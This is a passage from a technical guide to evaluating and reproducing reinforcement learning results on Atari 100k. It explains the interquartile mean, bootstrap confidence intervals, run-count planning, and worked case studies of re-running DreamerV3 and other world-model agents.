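| C | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 2.75 |

A quarter of 12 scores is three. Dropping the three lowest (0.00, 0.02 and 0.05) and the three highest (1.50, 2.50 and 6.00) leaves six:

IQM = (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 6 = 0.54.

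The mean of all 12 scores is 1.11, and the median of the three per-game averages is 0.50. If the best run on game C had scored 12 instead of 6, the mean would rise to 1.61 but the IQM would stay the same. If every run on game A had scored zero, the median would stay the same but the IQM would fall to 0.50. The IQM is thus less sensitive than the mean to a single exceptional run, and it uses more of the data than the median.

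The interquartile mean (IQM) is much less biased than the median. For SPR, going from 3 runs to 100 changes the expected median by 0.05 but the expected IQM by only 0.006. The IQM also has narrower confidence intervals, so detecting a given improvement takes fewer runs.

Because the IQM drops half of the scores, it reflects little of an agent's performance on its easiest and hardest games. In the runs of Feigenbaum and colleagues, MeanQ-BBF leads BBF in IQM, but the means calculated from their per-game scores are almost equal, at 2.00 and 1.97. MeanQ-BBF falls furthest behind on Breakout, where it scored 186.6 and BBF scored 341.6. That game alone lowers its mean by 0.20 relative to BBF's, but the IQM leaves out most of both agents' Breakout scores because they fall in the top quarter.

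A table of per-game averages also isn't enough to compute an IQM. Dropping the six lowest and six highest of BBF's 26 averages gives 0.89, while its IQM is 0.84. Recomputing a published IQM, for example with a different list of reference scores, requires the score of every run.

### The stratified bootstrap interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Researchers rarely know the distribution of an IQM, so they estimate its variation by resampling the scores they have. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) describes the steps:

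1. For each game separately, draw as many scores as there are runs. The draws are with replacement, so one run can appear several times and another not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of the drawn scores from all games.
3. Repeat both steps 50,000 times.
4. Sort the 50,000 IQMs and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

In the example above, one resample might give 0.25, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.05 for game A, 0.80, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 for game B, and 1.00, 1.00, 2.50 and 1.50 for game C. The IQM of these 12 scores is 0.61. "Stratified" means that each game's scores are resampled separately. Otherwise, a resample might contain seven scores from the easy game and one from the hard game, and the interval would partly reflect that imbalance.

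The interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment on the same games, not how the agent would do on other games. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, which gave much wider intervals because scores vary more between games than between runs. Resampling the games is an option when there are only one or two runs per game.

### The interval for a difference

Two agents can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, though overlap is often mistaken for evidence of no difference. Suppose both IQMs have a standard error of e (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated experiments). Each interval extends about 1.96e to either side, so the intervals overlap unless the gap is larger than 3.92e. But the standard error of the difference is √2 · e, so the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds about 2.77e.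 A gap between 2.77e and 3.92e is therefore significant at the 5% level even though the two agents' intervals overlap.

The correct method is to resample both agents in each repetition, subtract one IQM from the other and take the percentiles of the 50,000 differences. Using medians and five runs, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that DrQ(ε) is between 0.01 and 0.21 better than DER, an interval that excludes zero. For SPR and DrQ, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.18, which includes zero but also gains larger than most of those that papers report. An interval that includes zero often means only that the experiment was too small. For example, the comparison of SPR with DER was inconclusive with 5 to 15 runs but clearly favoured SPR with more.

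Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the confidence interval instead of labeling a difference "significant" or "not significant", because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

### Probability of improvement and performance profiles

The probability of improvement measures how consistently one agent beats another, which the IQM does not show. It is the chance that a random run of agent X scores higher than a random run of agent Y on the same game, averaged over the games. On one game, it is the share of all pairs of runs that X wins, with ties counting as half. If X scored 10, 20 and 30 and Y scored 15, 15 and 25, X wins five of the nine pairs, or 56%.

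A value of 50% means that neither agent tends to win, and an interval entirely above 50% is evidence that X tends to win. The measure does not reflect the size of the gain, so an agent that is 1% better in every run scores 100%, as does one that is twice as good. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and found that several published improvements were only 50–70% likely. One agent had a 40–50% chance of beating the agent it had supposedly improved on.

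For every score τ, a performance profile gives the share of runs, pooled over all games, that scored above τ, so it shows the whole distribution. In the example with 12 scores, 8 of the 12 runs are above 0.25, 5 above 0.5 and 3 above 1.0. One exceptional run can move the curve by at most 1/12 at any point, or 1/130 with five runs on 26 games. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is better by any of these summary scores, but curves often cross. After 200 million frames, IQN has a larger share of runs than Rainbow above every threshold from 2 upwards, but a smaller share above most lower thresholds. IQN is therefore stronger on games where both do very well, and Rainbow is stronger elsewhere.

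The profile also shows gains on hard games that may not affect the IQM or median. Schwarzer and colleagues used it to show that BBF does better than earlier agents on such games.

### Where the intervals fail

Resampling can only reuse observed scores, so if none of the runs happened to fail, the resulting interval doesn't account for the possibility of failure.

With three runs on a single game, a bootstrap resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of being the lowest score three times, and the same chance of being the highest score three times. Both exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores are symmetric around the true average, each run is equally likely to land above or below it, and all three land on the same side 25% of the time. The 95% interval therefore contains the true average only 75% of the time.

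Pooling 26 games makes the aggregate score much less noisy, because errors on different games partly cancel. Agarwal and colleagues drew small sets of DER runs and checked how often the confidence interval from each set contained the result from all 200 runs per game. Intervals for the IQM and median were reliable with about ten runs and too narrow with three. For a mean, resampling understates the standard error by about 18% with three runs, 11% with five and 5% with ten. With three runs, a researcher may need to set the confidence level above 95% to get true 95% coverage.

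Confidence intervals for the average score on a single game need at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games they were still too narrow with 30. The per-game intervals in *NASDAQ*, for example, come from resampling five runs and are probably too narrow. They still indicate that scores vary a lot, but they aren't reliable enough to decide which agent is better on a game.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes more pessimistically that a rigorous comparison with only a few runs per task may rarely be possible. It reports 1,000 simulated evaluations at each sample size, which measured how often the intervals failed. Some of its summary scores choose the weight of each task adversarially, which makes them harder to estimate than an IQM, so the finding does not contradict the result that ten runs suffice for an IQM on Atari 100k.

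### Planning the number of runs

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose it for a comparison on one task. If both agents have a standard deviation of σ between runs and the true difference is Δ, the usual approximation is

runs per agent = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ / Δ)².

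The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, where detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per version and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

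The BBF runs of Feigenbaum and colleagues allow the same calculation for Atari 100k. Combining the per-game standard deviations in their table for the 26 games gives a standard deviation of 0.154 for the mean normalized score of one full set of runs.

| Quantity | Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist score | 342 | 197 (a third) | 48 |
| Mean over 26 games | 0.154 | 0.197 (10%) | 10 |
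| Mean over 26 games | 0.154 | 0.099 (5%) | 39 |

Demon Attack accounts for half of the variance of the mean, which is one reason to prefer the IQM. The standard deviations come from only five runs, so the number of runs actually needed could be several times higher or lower. Colas and colleagues also warn that the error rates are inaccurate when scores violate the test's assumptions. This is common in reinforcement learning, for example when an agent either fails or succeeds.

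### Comparing a re-run with a published average

A published average from five runs is itself a noisy estimate. A researcher who treats it as the agent's true score will see failures to reproduce that are only chance. The comparison needs the uncertainty of both averages:

standard error of the difference = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs.

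Feigenbaum and colleagues report an average of 590.7 for BBF on Bank Heist, with a standard deviation of 342.1 over five runs. Suppose another group re-runs the agent five times and gets an average of 250 with a standard deviation of 200. The gap is 341 points, and the re-run scored less than half the published average. The calculation is:

- The published average contributes 342.1² / 5 = 23,406, and the re-run contributes 200² / 5 = 8,000.
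- The standard error of the difference is √31,406 = 177.
- For samples this small, the multiplier is about 2.41 instead of 1.96. It comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations themselves.
- The margin is 2.41 × 177 = 427, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −86 to 768.

The interval includes zero, so these ten runs don't show that the re-run failed. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on what the researcher assumes about the published average.

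| Assumption about the published average | Margin | Conclusion about the gap of 341 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the exact true score | ±248 | Real difference |
| Its standard deviation is unknown, but equal to the re-run's | ±351 | Inconclusive |
| Its standard deviation is 342, as printed | ±427 | Inconclusive |

When a paper reports no standard deviation, the standard deviation of the new runs is a reasonable substitute, but it can be far too low if those runs happen to agree. It is also important to check whether a "±" in a table is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so mistaking one for the other changes the margin considerably.

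Variation between test episodes doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, a re-run of STORM scored 18.7, against a published 11.0. The standard deviation was 1.6 over 20 test episodes of one trained agent, which gives a standard error of 0.36 and makes the gap of 7.7 look enormous. But BBF's five Pong runs had a standard deviation of 9.2, and if STORM varies as much, a gap of 7.7 is unremarkable.

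If all 26 games are compared separately, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm even when the re-run is perfect, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 74%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the Bonferroni correction, which here means testing each game at 0.05 / 26, or about 0.2%. With five runs, this would also miss most real differences. It is more useful to test one summary score and treat large gaps on single games as hints about where to look for a bug.

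The mean over the 26 games gives a much more sensitive test. BBF's published mean is 2.247, and the new runs' mean is 1.984. The standard error of the new mean is 0.154 / √5 = 0.069. If the published mean also came from five equally variable runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.097 and the margin is about 0.20. The gap of 0.26 is larger, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The new runs also used a lower replay ratio, which is consistent with their lower mean.

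If the original authors have released the score of every run, these approximations are unnecessary. The researcher can resample both sets of runs and calculate the interval for the difference in IQM directly. The two sets can differ in size, as long as each has the same number of runs for every game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reuses published DreamerV3 runs in this way. Only four were available for some games, so the comparison uses the first four seeds on every game, which keeps the games equally weighted and avoids choosing favourable runs.

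A re-run can also confirm a published score only to within some margin. Before starting, the researcher should decide how large a gap would matter, for instance 10% of the mean. If the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin, the re-run has confirmed the score. If the interval includes both zero and a gap of 30%, the experiment had too few runs to decide.

### Run counts and statistics in recent papers

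In 2021, most Atari 100k results came from three or five runs, and a few from 10 or 20. Five is still the usual number, although reporting has improved. The table lists recent Atari experiments, including some with other game sets or budgets. *MHWA* (2026) introduces a world-model agent and gives the scores of every run.

| Work | Games | Runs per game | Test of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
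| Peng and colleagues | Atari 100k | 5 | 100 episodes |
| *NASDAQ* | Atari 100k | 5 | 100 episodes |
| Feigenbaum and colleagues | Atari 100k | 5 | not stated |
| *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* | Pong, Atari 100k budget | 1 | 20 episodes |
| *MHWA* | 14 Atari games | 3 | 16 episodes |
| *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* | 10 Atari games, 200 million frames | 5 (DreamerV3: 4) | none, uses last 10% of training |

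The *MHWA* results show how little three runs can establish. The pooled IQM is 0.884 with a 95% interval from 0.736 to 1.031, even though the IQMs of the three runs look close together at 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844. Intervals from three runs also tend to be too narrow.

This interval also gives a rough idea of what differences five runs on 26 games can detect. They produce 130 scores instead of 42, which would shrink the margin from 0.15 to about 0.08 if the scores were equally variable. The margin for a difference between two agents would then be about 0.12. EASimulus leads Simulus by 0.09 in the results of Peng and colleagues, and MeanQ-BBF leads BBF by 0.12, so both leads are near or below this limit. The estimate could easily be off by a third because the games and agents differ, but neither paper gives an interval for the difference that would settle whether its lead is real. In *NASDAQ*,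 the IQMs of three agents are 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, which are too close to rank the agents.

Pham and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues but still use the median as their main measure, because extreme scores do not affect it, and report the IQM as well. On a set of ten games, their method did better than the baselines on average, but its results varied a lot between runs. An extended version, which turns the reward bonus on and off during training, beat the agent without the bonus by 17.4 points in the median, averaged over seeds. The median is a risky main measure for results this variable because it needs more runs than the IQM to give a tight interval.

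Later work has mostly kept the IQM but questioned what it leaves out. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that its confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average, though many researchers treat it as a measure of how much runs vary. The interval shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, while the variation between runs stays the same. Someone who can train an agent only once needs to know that variation. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs on each task, because it also covers skewed scores and occasional failures. With five runs, these percentiles are little more than the worst and best run, so following this advice requires far more runs than most Atari papers use.

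The choice of what to average can also matter as much as the number of runs. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, IQN and Rainbow swap places in the ranking when returns are averaged over all of training instead of the last 10%. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studies agents that learn from recorded data and also uses the IQM. It found that which algorithm appeared best depended on the metric, the datasets and the tuning budget. It also compares the variation between hyperparameter settings with the variation between seeds, and recommends a way of dividing the computing budget that reduces uncertainty more than extra seeds alone. In an Atari re-run that already has about ten runs per agent, testing a second set of baseline settings may therefore be more useful than another ten runs of the first.

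## Worked cases: re-running published Atari 100k agents

DreamerV3, the usual world-model baseline on Atari 100k, has two sets of published scores that differ widely on single games. One research group closely reproduced the 2023 scores. A GitHub user and a 2026 paper reported results from newer code that did not match several of the 2024 scores. Most of these re-runs differed from the original in more than one way, so they can't show whether the code, the settings, the scoring rule or chance caused a gap. A researcher who finds such a gap can check several possible causes without training anything, which helps because testing every combination of just three settings takes over 4,000 GPU-hours.

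### Two published versions of DreamerV3

Hafner and colleagues posted the DreamerV3 paper in January 2023 and revised it in April 2024. The agent also appears in a *Nature* article by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. The 2023 and 2024 versions have the same title, so readers often can't tell from a citation which version's scores a table contains.

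The agent changed too. DreamerV3 predicts returns as a weighted average of fixed values. The 2023 version averages these values on a logarithmic scale and converts the result back to an ordinary number, while the 2024 version averages the values themselves. If returns of 0 and 100 each have a weight of one half, the 2023 version predicts e^(ln(101) / 2) − 1 ≈ 9 and the 2024 version predicts 50.

The train ratio (replayed time steps per environment step) also changed. In *Atari100k Pong settings*, the GitHub user rsun0 gives it as 1,024 in the 2023 paper and 128 in the 2024 paper, while the configuration file in the newer code sets it to 256. With the same batch size, the 2023 agent made eight times as many updates as the 2024 one.

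The table compares both sets of published scores with two re-runs. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) re-ran the 2023 code, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026) re-ran the newer version. The last row gives the mean human-normalized score over all 26 games.

| Game | 2023 paper | Re-run of the 2023 version | 2024 paper | 2026 re-run of the newer version |
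|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82.7 |
| Pong | 18 | 18 | −4 | −5.5 |
| Breakout | 31 | 24 | 10 | 8.6 |
| Amidar | 139 | 175 | 97 | 293.6 |
| Bank Heist | 649 | 894 | 398 | 145.5 |
| Frostbite | 909 | 939 | 3,377 | 250.5 |
| Krull | 7,782 | 7,764 | 8,171 | 6,122 |
| Crazy Climber | 97,190 | 78,969 | 86,225 | 47,130 |
| Up N Down | 7,667 | 5,636 | 46,910 | 9,050.5 |
| Mean, all games | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

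A few games are enough to tell which DreamerV3 paper a table copied its scores from. Scores of 18 on Pong and 31 on Breakout come from the 2023 paper, while −4 and 10 come from the 2024 paper. *EfficientZero V2* and *NASDAQ* list different Bank Heist scores for DreamerV3 because one uses the 2023 score of 649 and the other uses the 2024 score of 398.

The higher mean in the 2024 paper comes entirely from Up N Down, where the score rose sixfold. The mean over the other 25 games is 1.14 in the 2023 paper and 1.13 in the 2024 paper. A new agent with a mean of 1.20 would beat DreamerV3's 2023 result but not its 2024 result.

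### A re-run that matched

Ma and colleagues needed a baseline for a method that balances the losses in DreamerV3's world model. They ran the official code at a named commit (8fa35f) with the official configuration and five seeds per game. Their mean human-normalized score was 1.08, close to the published 1.12. Crazy Climber accounts for 0.028 of the 0.044 gap.

The original paper averaged the returns of training episodes, whereas Ma and colleagues tested the agent on 100 separate episodes every 20,000 steps. They suggest that this explains some of the differences in results. But an agent that is still improving should score higher in separate tests than in its training episodes, so the shortfall on Crazy Climber is more likely due to chance.

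Their conclusion is the same with either baseline score. The new method has a mean of 1.365, 0.24 above the published DreamerV3 score and 0.285 above their own DreamerV3 score. But their experiment doesn't test the 2024 scores. They note that the public code changed several times after they first released their paper in February 2024.

### Five failures on Pong

rsun0 ran the newer code on Pong with the Atari 100k configuration, seeds 0 to 4 and 100 test episodes. Every run scored −21, the lowest possible score, and in sample games the agent did not seem to move. Three further experiments tried to find the cause:

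- The 2023 code scored 18 on average, as in the 2023 paper.
- The newer code with a train ratio of 128, as in the 2024 paper, still scored −21.
- The newer code with a smaller network of 12 million parameters also still scored −21.

The newer code matched the published scores on Alien, Amidar, Assault and Boxing but not on Asterix, Battle Zone and Up N Down. A badly broken installation would probably have failed on Boxing too.

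The successful Pong run probably differed in train ratio as well as code, so it doesn't show that the newer code is worse at the game. The 2023 paper used a train ratio of 1,024, four times the newer default. Running the newer code at 1,024 would separate the two explanations, but rsun0 lists no such run. The experiments suggest that neither the choice between 128 and 256 nor the size of the network is the whole cause.

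Five identical failures are more likely to be chance than they might seem. If every run of the newer version either learns Pong and scores 20 or fails and scores −21, the published average of −4 implies that about 41% of runs succeed. Five runs would then all fail with probability 0.59^5, or about 7%. This model may be too simple, since the run in the 2026 paper scored −5.5, which is between the two outcomes.

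The public code may also not be the program that produced the published scores, since its readme describes it as a reimplementation of DreamerV3. In the 2024 paper, Hafner and colleagues write that the public implementation reproduces all results. rsun0's runs do not disprove this, because software versions or hardware could also have caused the difference in scores.

### Four agents, one run each

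*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* re-ran four agents on all 26 games, and a fifth, DIAMOND, only on Pong, to study their world models. Each agent had one training run per game and 20 test episodes. The agents almost always took their policy's most probable action, whereas the original DreamerV3 samples actions from its policy.

DreamerV3 scored 47,130 on Crazy Climber, compared with a published 86,225. With the usual reference scores, this gap lowers the mean over 26 games by

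(86,225 − 47,130) / (35,829.4 − 10,780.5) / 26 = 1.56 / 26 = 0.06.

Up N Down contributes 0.13 to the total gap of 0.43, Krull 0.07 and James Bond 0.04. Together with Crazy Climber, these games account for about 70% of the gap. On Amidar, the re-run scored three times the published average, but this raises the mean by only 0.004 because both scores are far below the human reference of 1,719.5. On Private Eye, the score fell from 3,238 to 100, which lowers the mean by 0.002. The ratio between two raw scores is therefore a poor guide to which games need investigating.

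The next table gives the same comparison for all four agents, with means calculated from the per-game scores in the paper.

| Agent | Published mean | Re-run mean | Games where the re-run scored lower | Game with the largest normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 20 | Up N Down: 46,910 published, 9,050.5 re-run |
| STORM | 1.27 | 1.03 | 17 | Krull: 8,413 published, 4,382 re-run |
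| TWISTER | 1.62 | 1.41 | 10 | Gopher: 22,234 published, 1,817 re-run |
| Simulus | 1.65 | 1.73 | 15 | Road Runner: 24,471.8 published, 33,255 re-run |

TWISTER's re-run beat its published scores on 16 games, but its mean was lower because of Gopher alone. Since Simulus slightly exceeded its published mean, the test procedure doesn't lower every agent's scores. Simulus and TWISTER both scored around 90,000 on Crazy Climber, so a fault in the game itself probably doesn't explain DreamerV3's low score there.

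If the mean of one full set of runs varies as much for these agents as for BBF, the gap between one set and a published average of five has a standard error of about 0.17. The gaps for STORM and TWISTER are less than 1.5 standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. DreamerV3's gap is 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This test is rough because DreamerV3 may vary more than BBF.

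Choosing the most likely action instead of sampling could explain part of the gap. Rerunning the saved agents with sampled actions would test this. The number of test episodes matters less, since the standard deviation over 20 episodes on Crazy Climber was about 15,400, which gives a standard error of about 3,400, far less than the gap of 39,095.

On Pong, DreamerV3 scored 1.0 after 150,000 steps, compared with −5.5 at the Atari 100k budget. The agent was probably still improving when that budget ran out, so a change that slightly speeds up or delays learning could move its score by several points.

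STORM scored 18.7 on Pong in the re-run, against a published 11.0. The difference could reflect chance or a difference in code. For example, four runs scoring 19 and one scoring −21 would average 11, so a single successful run would score well above the published average. Judging the re-run by Pong alone would be misleading, because STORM did worse than published on 17 other games.

The Freeway results are harder to attribute to chance. TWISTER scored 0 in the re-run against a published 32, and STORM scored 0.2 against 34. Averages that high mean that nearly all the original runs learned the game. It is worth checking whether the original code has a special Freeway setting, as IRIS does, that the re-run left out.

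Runs of the same agent by students or users can also give a more favourable picture. *Re-DreamerV3*, a blog post on modifying the agent, used the public code with three seeds on Private Eye and two robot-control tasks. It reports results broadly consistent with the published ones, apart from a large gap on Private Eye that it attributes to variation between runs. That explanation is plausible because rewards in the game are so rare, but three seeds are too few to confirm it.

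### Different implementations of the same algorithm

Like DreamerV3, an earlier hyperbolic agent has been hard to reproduce, as Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Hyperbolic agents represent each state as a point in a curved space that suits tree-like structures, such as the branching futures of a game. Klein and colleagues trained theirs with PPO on Procgen, using six seeds.

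In their runs, the earlier agent had an IQM of 0.46 on the training levels, barely above the 0.45 of ordinary PPO. Their new agent reached 0.55. They suspect three main reasons for the failed reproduction:

- The earlier code does not set random seeds.
- They used a different implementation of the hyperbolic calculations.
- They used different versions of PyTorch and Python.

Missing seeds prevent an exact repeat, but they do not by themselves lower an average over many runs. They could explain a gap only if one of the two sets of runs was unusually lucky. The other two suspected causes could shift the average, and researchers could test them by running the earlier code unchanged with its original software versions. Another possible cause is that Klein and colleagues tested the agents slightly differently. Their experiments do not separate these explanations, so the lead they report for their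 new agent is over their own version of the earlier one.

*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared PPO, SAC and TD3 (another algorithm for continuous control) in the popular libraries Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. With five runs per experiment, the libraries largely matched the original papers' results, but the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters sometimes performed significantly differently across libraries. The ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same when the settings matched, but not when each library used its own defaults.

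Janssens also describes an experiment by Hundal and colleagues, who ran PPO implementations from five libraries on 56 Atari games with PPO's original hyperparameters. Three of the implementations exceeded human performance in half of the experiments, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. A paper that takes its baseline from a weak implementation could therefore report a large gain without improving on the algorithm. Janssens traces these differences to details in the code, some of which stabilize training while others depart from the published formulas.

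The DreamerV3 re-implementation that Peng and colleagues used has a mean of 1.150, between the two published means, so it does not look weak overall. But it scored 9.5 on Freeway, where both versions of the original paper report 0, so a similar mean is not enough to show that two implementations behave the same way.

### An order for finding the cause

When a re-run misses a published score, the cheapest checks should come first.

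1. Find out which version of the paper the score comes from and which code commit belongs to it. For DreamerV3, Pong and Breakout identify the version. If the code has changed since publication, run the older commit too. Boxing is a useful first game because both versions score about 80, so a much lower score points to a faulty installation. It can't show which version is running.

2. Print the full configuration that the program uses, including defaults and command-line changes, and compare it with the paper line by line. For DreamerV3, this would reveal the two train ratios of 128 and 256. The counts of updates, agent steps and frames in the log should match the paper too.

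3. Apply the original scoring rule to the saved agents. This takes no new training, so it is easy to compare sampled with most-likely actions, and 20 test episodes with 100. If the original score is an average over training episodes, the training log may already contain the figures needed.

4. Repeat the unchanged configuration with new seeds on the games with the largest gaps. If the gap disappears, chance is a sufficient explanation, and there is no reason to tune anything.

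5. Change one setting at a time, starting with those that differ from the original. Candidates include the train ratio, the number format and the software versions.

These steps won't always give a clear answer. For example, step 1 can fail if the original code is unavailable, and a new implementation might differ in many undocumented ways. The quick checks are still worth doing before training, because they narrow the list of settings to test.

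### What the search costs

If three settings remain, each with two possible values, testing all eight combinations with five runs on each of 26 games takes 8 × 26 × 5 = 1,040 runs. The 2026 re-runs of DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours per game on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, so the full test would take 4,160 to 4,680 GPU-hours, or about six months on one card. For DIAMOND, at 145 to 150 hours per run, it would take more than 17 years.

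The estimate also assumes that no setting changes the running time. Raising DreamerV3's train ratio from 256 to 1,024 quadruples the number of updates and could make those runs take nearly four times as long.

Smaller experiments can reduce compute time. The table compares designs, assuming four hours per run. The uncertainty column gives the standard error of one setting's average effect as a multiple of the full test's standard error, if the variance between runs is the same for every combination of settings.

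| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 combinations, 5 runs per game | 1,040 | 4,160 | 1 |
| Original settings plus 3 single changes, 5 runs | 520 | 2,080 | 2 |
| 4 chosen combinations, 5 runs | 520 | 2,080 | 1.4 |
| All 8 combinations, 1 run | 208 | 832 | 2.2 |
| All 8 combinations, 4 games only, 5 runs | 160 | 640 | depends on the games |

Changing one setting at a time gives results that are easy to interpret, but it uses the runs inefficiently because it estimates each effect from only two of the four configurations. It also misses interactions between settings, such as the one between BBF's weight decay and replay ratio.

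The design with four chosen combinations uses every run to estimate the effect of each setting. For settings A, B and C, the researcher runs the original configuration and three others, one changing A and B, one changing A and C, and one changing B and C. The effect of A is the average score of the two configurations that change A minus the average of the two that don't.

A joint effect can look like the effect of a single setting. Suppose changing A does nothing, and changing B and C together lowers the mean score by 0.2, although changing either alone does no harm. One of the two configurations that leave A unchanged has both B and C changed, so the average of those two falls by 0.1, and changing A appears to improve the score by 0.1. A researcher who finds an effect this way should confirm it by changing that setting alone.

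Doing one run per combination takes the least compute needed to cover all 26 games. It can detect a setting that changes the average a lot, but it gives little information about any single game. For example, if some runs learn Pong and others fail completely, one run per combination would be a poor way to investigate that game.

Up N Down, Krull, Crazy Climber and James Bond account for most of DreamerV3's gap in the 2026 re-run, and testing eight combinations on only these games takes 160 runs. The comparison should use fresh runs of the unchanged configuration instead of the original low scores. If bad luck contributed to those scores, new runs would tend to score higher even with no change in settings. The conclusion would also apply only to the selected games.

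Existing subsets of games don't solve this problem. Klein and colleagues used Atari-5, five games chosen because they best predict performance across the full Atari benchmark. Only two of them, Battle Zone and Qbert, are in Atari 100k, and games that predict scores after long training may not predict scores after 100,000 steps.

If many settings differ, a researcher can switch half of them to the original values, see whether the gap closes, and then repeat with the half that matters. For ten settings, this takes about four rounds, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024 configurations. With four games and five runs per game, each round tests one new configuration in 20 runs, or about 80 GPU-hours. But if noise or interactions between settings cause a wrong decision in an early round, later rounds will test the wrong settings. It is safer to finish by testing the suspected setting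 alone on all 26 games.

### What to publish

The main file of a published re-run should have one row per training run, with the agent, game, seed and end-of-training score. For one agent with five runs on each of 26 games, this is 130 rows. Adding the return of each test episode, at 100 episodes per run, gives 13,000 numbers, which is still a small file. Researchers should include failed runs and the reason for each failure. The 2023 DreamerV3 paper also released training curves for all methods, which let others compare how quickly the agents learned.

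A report should include a log of software and hardware and the complete configuration the program used, because defaults can change between commits. rsun0's report is useful partly because it gives the command, the seeds and the graphics card, so another user can repeat the same test. Ma and colleagues name a commit, which lets others repeat the test of the 2023 agent even though the public code has since changed. Janssens also recommends naming the source of each implementation, since "PPO" alone does not identify the program.

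The paper should also list every departure from the original, including those that seem harmless. The 2026 re-runs are a good model. Their appendix states that each result comes from one training seed and 20 test episodes, that Breakout uses sampled actions, and that Simulus starts most games with a random number of no-ops to avoid repeating the same episode. It also notes that the published scores may come from different test procedures.

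The results table should show the published score, with the version it comes from, beside the re-run score. If the two scores differ and the cause is unknown, the paper should say so and show whether its new method still beats the higher one.
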